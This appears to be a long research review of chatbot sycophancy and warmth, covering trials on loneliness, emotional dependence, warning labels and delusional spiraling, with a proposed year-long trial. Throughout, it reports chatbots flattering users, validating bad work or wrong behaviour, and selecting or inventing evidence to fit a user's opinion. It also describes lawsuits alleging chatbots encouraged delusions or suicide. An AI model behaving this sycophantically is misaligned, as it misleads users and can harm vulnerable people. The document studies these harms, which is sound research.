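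The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the same model. They made the versions by adding or subtracting different amounts of a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with seeking a relationship. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The table compares the warm and cold versions, using ratings out of 100 except where noted.

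| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful | No reliable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
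| Social health after a month | No reliable difference |

People grew tired of the warm versions and slowly came to like the cold ones more. A company that relied on first impressions would overestimate how much its users like a friendly chatbot in the long run, and the three-turn choice in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues may have the same problem.

The evidence of wanting is a bit weaker. People's sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week in every group, and slightly faster with the warm versions. But most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some might have been sad at the end of any month-long routine. When the researchers offered people extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, about 44% took it, but the warm versions as a group didn't get reliably more goodbyes than the cold ones.

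About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency. Some people would show this pattern just because their ratings varied randomly, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. The researchers estimate that for every hundred people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about four more showed the pattern. The estimate rose to about nine when people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics.

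These results don't quite match the cycle that filter research predicts. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth, not its validation, and a chatbot can seem warm by claiming to have had a hard day without praising the user's plans. People also wanted the warm versions more without becoming measurably more anxious or depressed, so they may simply have formed a habit.

The effect of agreement may also wear off more slowly than that of warmth. Kirk's participants felt less understood over the weeks, especially with the warm versions. In the three-week trial, however, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt better understood.

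### A month with ChatGPT

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a trial of similar length, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed the results of 981 of them. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

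People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month more emotionally dependent on it (coefficient 0.10). They were also slightly lonelier (0.03) and socialised less (−0.05). These links held after the researchers accounted for people's starting scores.

However, people chose how long to keep talking after the first five minutes, so something else, such as a break-up during the month, could have made them both talk more and feel lonelier. People talked for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, though one person averaged 28.

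*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) analysed this trial together with ordinary ChatGPT use. In both, it found signs of emotional dependence among the heaviest users, such as the top tenth. Most people's conversations were fairly neutral or about tasks, but a small group of heavy users often had emotional ones. An average over all users could easily miss harm to this group. However, the analysis can't show that ChatGPT made them dependent.

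The random assignments provide better evidence of cause and effect, but they don't show much. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06). People who used either of the two voices were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. By contrast, *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

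The small differences are doubtful partly because the researchers adjusted them for time spent with ChatGPT. The assignments changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. If longer conversations make people lonelier, the adjustment would remove part of the harm the expressive voice did.

The trial also wasn't designed to test validation. ChatGPT validated users' feelings in about 15% of its text messages, 11% of its messages in the expressive voice and 9% in the neutral voice. The text users, who got the most validation, were also the most dependent, which hints at a link, but typing and talking differ in many other ways. Loneliness fell slightly over the month across the trial, but there was no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT was responsible.

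It's also unclear whether the questionnaires measured what people mean by dependence. The average score for emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people reported little of it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own sense of depending on AI didn't match some existing measures, particularly those based on time spent.

### Who people would rather talk to

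A later analysis of the same trial looked at a different outcome. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report how many people would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI or with a human. (People could choose both.)

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
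| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations with ChatGPT seems to have made people more willing to confide in AI and less willing to confide in humans, while a month of impersonal conversations didn't. This is some of the best evidence for a self-reinforcing habit, although the personal group didn't become more emotionally dependent in the earlier analysis. People can apparently come to prefer ChatGPT for certain conversations without feeling they need it.

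But the groups already differed before the trial, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand trials. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, so perhaps those who disliked confiding in AI were more likely to drop out when assigned personal topics. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preference, but the people who stayed may have differed in other ways too.

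Their laboratory experiments are less open to this objection. 944 people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger, both instructed to be supportive. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Talking to the AI shifted preferences even among people who had initially wanted a human. But a stranger is a weak alternative to the AI, and people who wanted a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than they had expected.

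Validation may be part of the attraction. In the month-long trial, people whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, with the odds about doubling for each standard deviation increase in validation. However, the odds also nearly doubled for people who shared more of their problems, which gives a chatbot more feelings to validate, so the analysis can't separate the effect of validation from that of sharing problems.

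### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best case for companion AI. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In another experiment, the companion reduced loneliness over a week. Feeling heard, the sense that the chatbot listened with attention, empathy and respect, explained more of the relief than its conversational skill did.

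That is encouraging, because a chatbot could make people feel heard without telling them that they are right. But relief after a conversation is what we should expect both from a helpful tool and from a reinforcing cycle. Suppose Olga and Tom both rate their loneliness out of 100 before and after talking to a chatbot, with these invented results:

| | First chat | A chat four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
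| Olga | 60 → 50 | 45 → 35 |
| Tom | 60 → 50 | 70 → 60 |

Each chat makes Olga and Tom 10 points less lonely. Olga needs the chatbot less over time, while Tom gets lonelier between chats and has more reason to come back. To distinguish these patterns, researchers have to track how lonely people are before each chat, for long enough that the difference shows, and compare them with a similar group that doesn't use the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues had a comparison group in their week-long study, but a week isn't long for a cycle like Tom's to develop.

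Longer trials have mostly found neither pattern. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups didn't differ reliably in loneliness or social health.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 students in their first semester of university. Each day, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some talked to a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

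| Trial | Length | Comparison | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No reliable difference |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Supportive chatbot or journal | No reliable difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | No reliable difference* |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Lower after two weeks without AI |

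*Combined with social connectedness in a single score.

These results will disappoint anyone who hopes that chatbots will cure loneliness. They are also evidence against a fast cycle in which a few minutes of companionship a day makes people lonelier, because Replika users did no worse than people who played Wordle.

The Replika group didn't become dependent on the app, either. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group. But people are especially likely to keep playing Wordle, and those who seek out a companion app may get more attached to it than people who are paid to try one.

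One result from this trial hints at a cycle. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game players after one week (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not after three. Talking to the chatbot may have increased a need that it didn't satisfy. It may equally have made people want to see their friends, which would be good.

Relief and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users of companion AI but used it in more problematic ways. Measuring only their loneliness would make the app look successful.

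### What happens when people stop?

If people depend on AI emotionally, they should be distressed when they lose it. Some Replika users reported intense feelings of loss when the company changed the app. But in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI for two weeks had no significant effect on regular ChatGPT users' emotional state, and they became less lonely.

Two weeks after the ban on using AI ended, the participants who had been banned were still less lonely than the comparison group (by 0.16 standard deviations). They also felt more competent (by 0.18), as we might expect if AI had led them to think less of what they could do alone. But the difference in how competent they felt appeared only after the ban ended, which is hard to explain, and about three in ten participants didn't answer the final survey.

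Long-standing users benefited most from giving up AI, but those who had used it for more minutes a day benefited no more than others. The second result fits poorly with the idea that heavy use causes the loneliness Fang and colleagues found in heavy users.

The experiment probably excluded the most dependent people, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Even so, 19% of those in the two-week group who finished the study used AI when they weren't supposed to and lost an $80 bonus. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so they may have needed it more for work than for comfort.

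### Does loneliness lead to use, or use to loneliness?

Longer studies have followed people who choose how much to use chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. Participants answered the survey four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

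The study found evidence that chatbot use and loneliness each lead to the other, but the two directions showed up on different measures. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later felt lonelier, based on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't make them feel less connected. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. The evidence on selfie editing is about as uneven, although there the weaker evidence was for unhappiness leading to editing.

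Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later (a coefficient of 0.32) and told them more about themselves (0.28). Those who first sought companionship later used chatbots more intensively (0.40).

But greater involvement doesn't necessarily mean greater insecurity. Use at the start had no reliable direct link to well-being a year later (−0.03). The indirect link, through use at the time of the second survey, was small and may only mean that unhappy people were using chatbots more by then. A quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI, so many people evidently can stop.

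None of these studies measured whether validation leaves people less sure of their own worth or judgement, which is the step that matters most for the prediction. Loneliness is at best a rough substitute, because someone with plenty of friends may still be unable to send an email until a chatbot has approved it.

### Who is most at risk?

A group can be at greater risk because its members use chatbots more, or because the same amount of use affects them more. Surveys do not separate these two explanations. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companion AI had lower well-being. This could mean that chatbots are bad for isolated people, or that isolated people turn to them when they feel worst.

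Fang and colleagues set the same minimum amount of ChatGPT use for every participant. People who were more prone to attachment or tended to avoid their emotions became lonelier over the month. People who had used companion AI before the trial were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end. But the trial had no group that went without AI, so it can't show that ChatGPT affected these people differently, and those who became lonelier might have done so anyway.

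Ibrahim and colleagues did have a suitable comparison, and found that the effects of sycophancy on their main outcomes didn't depend on the strength of people's social networks. This is modest evidence that isolated people aren't especially susceptible to sycophancy, though they may still be exposed to more of it.

The comparison with filters would be most useful for self-esteem, because the filter results were surprising. In the British make-up experiment, confident women were affected worst, while in Norway insecure women felt closer to their ideal. No chatbot trial has tested whether self-esteem alone changes how validation affects people.

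Guingrich and Graziano came closest. They combined self-esteem with loneliness, social health, neuroticism and the number of mental health conditions to sort Replika users into 31 vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people. The two groups reported similar effects on their social lives. But a comparison this small could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, and combining five measures could hide an effect of any one of them. The researchers also didn't deliberately vary how much the chatbot validated people. They measured self-esteem in all four surveys but didn't compare it as an outcome between the chatbot and word-game groups.

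In one of their two exploratory analyses, people with lower self-esteem were more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. The other analysis didn't identify self-esteem as a factor. This is weak evidence that insecure people may benefit more from a companion chatbot, as filter research would suggest.

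The biggest gap in the evidence is on teenagers, because none of these trials recruited schoolchildren. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, more than half of them at least a few times a month. Results for adults may not hold for 14-year-olds, who are still forming their friendships and their opinions of themselves. De Freitas, whose experiments are the most favourable to companion AI, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots for lonely young or elderly people would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

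People who compulsively seek reassurance are another concern, since a chatbot will give it as often as they ask. But none of the trials specifically recruited people with this problem or counted how often participants repeated a question. Using a chatbot for five minutes a day on a set topic would be unlikely to reveal compulsive reassurance-seeking.

### Delusions and lawsuits

The most serious reports concern people who became delusional or suicidal while talking to a chatbot. Sycophancy could contribute to such crises. If a man says his neighbours are sending him coded messages, a friend will probably look worried, but a sycophantic chatbot might help him decode them. Kirk and colleagues found no harm to the average user's mental health, but they take reports of these crises as a sign that vulnerable people can be seriously harmed.

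A case report can show that a chatbot conversation can lead to a delusion, and how it happened. A detailed record is fairly convincing if the delusion grew out of the conversation, faded when the person stopped using the chatbot and came back when they started again. But case reports can't show how common this is, because nobody reports the cases where a chatbot talked someone out of a delusion.

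They also can't easily rule out coincidence. If two in 10,000 people would have a first episode of psychosis each year with or without chatbots, that would be 100,000 people a year among the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. Many of them would have long, strange conversations with ChatGPT around the time they became ill.

Trials have the opposite weakness, since they can miss rare harms. Even if a chatbot had made none of 981 participants delusional, the true rate could still be as high as three in a thousand, or 1.5 million of those 500 million users. The trials also didn't measure delusions, only outcomes such as loneliness and mood.

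Families and users have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions or suicide and that the company hadn't built in adequate safeguards. The parents of Adam Raine brought one of these cases after he died by suicide at 16. OpenAI has denied responsibility in that case.

These are allegations, and people sue only when something has gone badly wrong. A court could also decide whether OpenAI was to blame for one death without settling how often validation makes people ill. Still, the lawsuits could produce evidence that researchers rarely get, such as complete conversations and OpenAI's records of what it knew. The conversations would at least show whether a user's beliefs were already fixed when the chatbot began to agree with them.

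## Does knowing that the picture or the praise is exaggerated protect people?

Filter users usually know they are looking at an altered face. Most of Niu's students knew the app was in beauty mode and felt prettier anyway, and the women who felt worse after editing a selfie knew they had altered it. But neither experiment varied what people knew, so the best evidence on whether knowing helps comes from studies of labels on retouched pictures of other people.

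### Labels on retouched pictures

Labels telling women that a model's picture isn't realistic don't seem to work. They are meant to stop women from comparing themselves with the picture, as The Conversation's *This image has been digitally altered* explains. McComb and Mills (2020) reviewed the experiments, and according to York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women*, 11 studies found that labels didn't reduce the dissatisfaction women felt after seeing pictures of thin models.

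Some labels made things worse for women they were supposed to help. Warning labels increased body dissatisfaction among women who were already dissatisfied and had adopted thinness as their ideal. Labels that listed what had been altered had the same effect on women who often compared their looks with other people's. According to York University, women who already restricted their eating ate less after seeing a model with a warning label than after seeing her without one. These results are for subgroups, so they are more likely to be flukes.

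In *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) tracked the eyes of 60 women as they looked at fashion advertisements and found that the women did look at the labels. Some women read that a particular body part had been altered and then looked at it, which could explain why detailed labels backfire. On average, though, women who saw the labels didn't look at any body part more than the other women did.

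A more likely reason that labels fail is that they correct the belief that a picture is real, but people can compare themselves with a picture without believing that. A woman can know that a waist is retouched and still want it. She can probably also know that her own face is filtered and still want to look that way.

### The cost to the person in the picture

Labels can also change what viewers think of the person pictured. McGill University's *Posting digitally enhanced photos of yourself could have a social cost* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers applied beauty filters to photos of 60 women at five strengths, from none to full, producing 300 images. They randomly labelled half of the images "edited" and half "unedited", so an untouched photo could carry the "edited" label. 76 students rated how attractive each woman was and imagined what she would be like as a friend.

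The "edited" label didn't change how attractive the students found the women, but it made students expect them to be worse friends and less enjoyable company. Heavier filtering had a similar effect on these expectations, although students also imagined that the more heavily filtered women had more friends. Moderate filtering made women look most attractive, and the strongest filtering did little better than none.

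The students therefore thought less of the woman for editing her photo but were just as impressed by her face. They were judging a stranger from a single photo, and people who know her might be more forgiving.

### Media literacy

Someone who knows how such pictures are made doesn't need a label on each one. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* measured this knowledge with six statements, including one that most appearance images on social media are digitally altered. Women who scored higher tended to be less anxious about their looks (a correlation of −.44) and to use filters less (−.47). But this knowledge didn't reliably weaken the link between anxiety and fear of other people's judgement, though the study could have missed a small effect.

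In an exploratory test, the link between fear of other people's judgement and filter use six months later was stronger among women with more media literacy. Ma and colleagues suggest that a woman who knows everyone else edits their pictures may feel exposed if she doesn't edit hers.

This was the only significant result of three such tests. The researchers didn't correct for running three, but the result would have stayed significant if they had (p = .001). A more ordinary explanation is that women with low media literacy already used filters more, so fear had less room to increase their use. The result also doesn't mean that teaching media literacy would make women use more filters, since the women with the highest media literacy used them least.

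### Do chatbot users notice the flattery?

Many people don't notice the exaggeration, at least at first. The students in *Invisible Saboteurs* used a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one in the same session, and 12 of the 24 said they noticed no difference. Those who did notice one didn't mention that it had affected their work.

People who use chatbots for months have more opportunity to find out. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, all from the second half of 2025. Users described several ways of catching sycophancy:

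- They noticed stock praise, such as "excellent question" in reply to a routine one.
- They proposed ideas they knew were bad. One user tried this with plans for a startup, and ChatGPT supported them regardless of merit.
- They put the same question to another chatbot, or checked a book or search engine.
- They asked a question again with a different slant and saw the answer change to suit it.

Some users then gave ChatGPT standing instructions to challenge them, or learned to ask questions without revealing the answer they hoped for. Others skipped the compliments, switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Some welcomed the validation, especially people coping with trauma or isolation. Positive feelings about sycophancy were about as common as serious concerns (roughly 10% and 9% of the discussions). These shares are rough because the researchers estimated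 them by counting words. The discussions are also unlikely to include users who never notice sycophancy, since they have no reason to post about it.

One user's story resembles the drop that filter research predicts. ChatGPT's praise had convinced them that a project would succeed. When they learned that ChatGPT tends to flatter users, they lost all motivation, gave up the project and felt unable to tell what was real. The harm seems to have come from finding out late, so knowing earlier might have protected them.

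### A warning above the chat

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether warning people in advance helps. 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one of three banners above the chat, or none. The first said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

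The table compares each banner with no banner, as *d*.

| | "AI, not human" | Warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | No reliable difference | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Seeing the chatbot as objective | No reliable difference | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Intention to return | No reliable difference | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
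| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

*Statistically significant.

Telling people that the chatbot is AI, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as the focus of recent legislative proposals, had no detectable effect. The warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, but didn't reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but not how it influences them.

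That claim is too strong for people's sense of being in the right. The warnings reduced it by almost as much as they reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity, and the true reduction could be about 0.2. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that would matter, so they can't rule out a meaningful reduction. But even 0.2 is modest compared with the effect of about 0.6 in Cheng's live chat experiment, though that experiment compared the sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one.

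The warnings may have had limited effect because they didn't make people feel any less understood. If that feeling is what persuades people, doubting the chatbot's objectivity won't help much. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but think it happens to be right about them. The warning makes this easy because it is about what happens when you are wrong, and someone who feels sure they are right has no reason to apply it to themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2010 study in which flattery from other people influenced behaviour even when its targets recognised it as insincere.

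### Do people allow for flattery anyway?

Some evidence suggests that they do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Before each final decision, the researchers randomly assigned them to talk to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none.

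The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. Even so, the gap between the decisions of people leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap should have grown if people had taken the arguments at face value, and 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the user, and the gap was about the same as without any chatbot.

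Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and allow for it, so only unexpected flattery sways them. In support of this, the ordinary chatbot brought decisions closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, who may not have learned how much flattery to expect.

However, the researchers didn't measure whether people discounted what the chatbot said. The chatbot also gave people useful information, which alone could have made their decisions more similar. And most of the tasks were small economic decisions that had little to do with people's self-image. The people who saw the warning banners were discussing their own behaviour with a chatbot instructed to take their side, so it may have given them few opposing arguments to take seriously.

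### When discounting the praise isn't enough

To discount praise correctly, people need to know how much the chatbot flatters them, not just that it does. Suppose half of Ravi's short stories are good. The chatbot calls every good one brilliant, and also a share *s* of the bad ones. When it calls a story brilliant, the chance that the story really is good is:

chance = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × s) = 1 ÷ (1 + s)

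If the chatbot calls 80% of bad stories brilliant, the chance is 56%, hardly better than before Ravi asked. But if he thinks it calls only 20% of them brilliant, he will put the chance at 83%. He has discounted the praise and is still much too confident. He could also discount the praise too much. If the chatbot never praised bad stories but he assumed it praised everything, he would learn nothing from deserved praise.

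Repeated praise can mislead a writer even if he knows how often a chatbot praises bad stories. Suppose he starts out 50% sure that his story is good, and the chatbot calls bad stories "brilliant" 80% as often as good ones. If he asks about the same story ten times and counts each "brilliant" as new evidence, he will end up 90% sure that it's good, since 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.90. But a chatbot that flatters a bad story once will probably do so again, so ten answers give him little more evidence than one.

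A chatbot can also mislead people without exaggerating. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the real rule and the wrong guess. People who instead saw random sequences of even numbers, which could expose a wrong guess, found the rule five times as often as users of the ordinary chatbot.

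An example the chatbot picks because it fits a guess is not evidence for that guess. The paper shows mathematically that if people treat such examples as independent evidence, each person becomes more confident in some hypothesis, but the group gets no closer to the truth. To discount the examples properly, people would have to know how the chatbot chose them.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who do know this. Each simulated user starts out undecided about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds:

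1. The user states an opinion, which is more likely to be the one they currently favour.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time.
3. It either reports one of them at random or says whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make it up.
4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability.

The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of something false. Among users who thought the chatbot was impartial, this happened more often the more sycophantic it was, and it happened to half of them when every reply was sycophantic. It happened far less often to users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how much from its replies. But these users still did worse than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, they noticed the pattern and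 stopped trusting the chatbot.

These informed users were more easily misled by a chatbot that could only select true facts than by one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

The simulation shows that knowledge can't remove all the risk, but suggests that good knowledge removes most of it. When people who understand exactly how a chatbot works and reason perfectly are 99% sure of something, they should be wrong only about one time in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Real users are unlikely to do so well. Chandra and colleagues point to two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Transcripts show that both came to suspect sycophancy, yet their delusions continued.

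### Turning the flattery off

A filter user can see how much the filter flatters them by turning it off, but a chatbot user normally gets only one answer, with no franker one to compare it to.

Participants in Naveed and Fain's experiments were in this position because each used only one of the four versions of the chatbot. In the policy discussions, they trusted the ordinary version more than the objective one (4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.73). But people changed their opinions in about 37% of the discussions, with no reliable difference between versions, so trust was evidently a poor guide to whether a chatbot had changed someone's mind.

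People who revised emails with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version and 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. Writers who got the gentler feedback didn't have a longer draft to compare with their own, but they may not have missed much, since the emails ended up about equally good.

Chatbot users can partly turn off the flattery by hiding what they want to hear. Naveed and Fain tested the versions on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a comment from the user. When the ordinary version's feedback changed, it became more positive about 80% of the time if the user claimed to have written the work, and 95% of the time if the user claimed to really like it. Ravi would therefore probably get a franker opinion of his story if he didn't say whose it was. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the British government's AI Security Institute,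 also reports that how users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic the replies are.

Telling the chatbot to be objective also helps, but doesn't eliminate the flattery. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the instruction reduced the share of replies that validated the user from 78% to 50%. The chatbot still told both people in a conflict that they weren't at fault in 19% of cases, compared with 25% without the instruction. Some of those verdicts may have been fair, since sometimes neither person is to blame.

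Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, and every one gave more arguments for the side the user leaned toward than against it. If two chatbots agree with Ravi, they may both be favoring the side he leaned toward. If he asks about the quarrel with his sister but leaves out what he said to her, even a completely frank chatbot can judge only his version of it.

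## What long-term measurements would settle the question?

The longest chatbot trials described so far lasted four weeks, and none ended with someone honestly telling participants what was wrong with their work. Filter research predicts that the harm comes around when people hear such criticism. To test this, researchers would have to let people use a validating chatbot for months, take it away, and then give them frank criticism.

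Several teams have registered new trials, including one with 10,000 people and one that lasts six months. But neither varies how much the chatbot validates people, so settling the question requires a different trial.

### Four groups

Researchers would recruit adults who already use chatbots and randomly assign each of them to one of four groups, for at least six months and preferably twelve:

- **Validating:** a warm chatbot that affirms what users think and do about as often as popular chatbots do.
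- **Candid:** an equally warm chatbot that tells users when their work is weak or they seem to be in the wrong.
- **Neutral:** a polite, impersonal chatbot that sets out several points of view without choosing one.
- **No assigned chatbot:** people carry on as before, with whatever AI they already use.

Studies should last at least six months, because Feng and colleagues saw women's satisfaction with their bodies fall between surveys six months apart. A single session can miss effects that take longer to appear. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth made no reliable difference to how many people stayed to say goodbye to it after one conversation. After a month of use, warmth did make a difference, and moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes.

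| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Validating and candid | Unearned approval, since both are equally warm |
| Candid and neutral | Warmth and frank opinions together |
| Validating and neutral | Warm approval, compared with a plain tool |
| Any chatbot and no assigned chatbot | Having an extra chatbot to confide in |

The comparison between validating and candid chatbots matters most and is the hardest to set up. Naveed and Fain's participants found the objective chatbot less respectful than the others, so researchers would have to keep adjusting the candid version until people in a pilot study rated it as equally warm. Ibrahim and colleagues checked their chatbots with tests before the study, an AI model that judged a sample of the conversations, and participants' ratings. A year-long trial should repeat these checks every month, because a chatbot that remembers its user may drift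 towards agreement. The researchers should also run an open model themselves, since a company could change or retire its model halfway through.

People's moods and friendships change over a year whatever chatbot they use, so the trial needs a group with no assigned chatbot. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* notes that the month-long ChatGPT trial lacked such a group. People in this group would still use AI, though. Paying 560 people $40 a week to avoid it, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks, would cost about $1.2 million over a year.

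### Withdrawal and criticism

At the end of the main period, everyone, including the group without an assigned chatbot, would give up all AI for two weeks. Zhao and colleagues have shown how to do this. Their browser extension could detect ChatGPT use even on a person's other devices, because it read the account's list of recent conversations.

In their trial, they asked the comparison group to give up AI for one day, partly so that similar numbers would drop out of both groups. Even so, 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. One likely reason is that people in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn less than $6. A new trial should offer every group the same amount.

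Every three months, and again after the two weeks without AI, people would write something short without help, such as a story or a proposal, and predict its score out of 100. Two assessors who didn't know the writer's group would then score it.

error = predicted score − assessors' score

After the final piece, an editor would send each person a frank letter about its most serious weaknesses, following the same plan for everyone. Before learning the score, people would predict it again. Suppose Ravi first predicts 75 for his story and the assessors give it 55, an error of 20. His second prediction could show several things:

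| Second prediction | Error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 2 | The letter corrected him |
| 74 | 19 | He dismissed the letter |
| 40 | −15 | He lost more confidence than the letter justified |

Based on filter research, we expect the last of these more often in the validating group. The researchers should ask again a month later, since many people feel crushed by an editor's letter for a day and then recover.

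A random half of each group would also get a letter halfway through the trial, while participants assigned a chatbot could still use it. This would show whether people paste the criticism into the chat and end up unaffected by it. It would also test whether insecurity leads people to seek validation, for which the filter studies found only patchy evidence. If people who got a letter asked for more reassurance that week than people who didn't, the letter must have caused the difference. The researchers would have to count only requests for approval, because a letter also gives people something new to talk about.

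The candid group makes the results harder to interpret, because a year of frank feedback may lower its members' opinion of their writing, and that lower opinion may be accurate. It would be striking if the validated group ended up with a lower opinion of their writing than the candid group. But the filter forecast also requires the validated group to end up lower than the people with no assigned chatbot, who show what would have happened without one.

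### What to measure

The table matches each of the five predictions to a measure.

| Prediction | Main measures | How often |
|---|---|---|
| People think less of their unvalidated selves | Actual and ideal ratings; predicted and real scores | Ratings monthly, scored work every three months |
| Ordinary responses satisfy people less | Rating of a fixed reply from an imaginary friend; satisfaction with real friends; friends' reports | Every three months |
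| Insecurity and validation reinforce each other | Questions about reassurance-seeking; usage logs | Monthly; logs throughout |
| The risk depends on prior self-esteem | Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale | Twice before the trial, then every three months |
| Knowing about the flattery hardly helps | Estimates of how often the chatbot praises bad work | Every three months |

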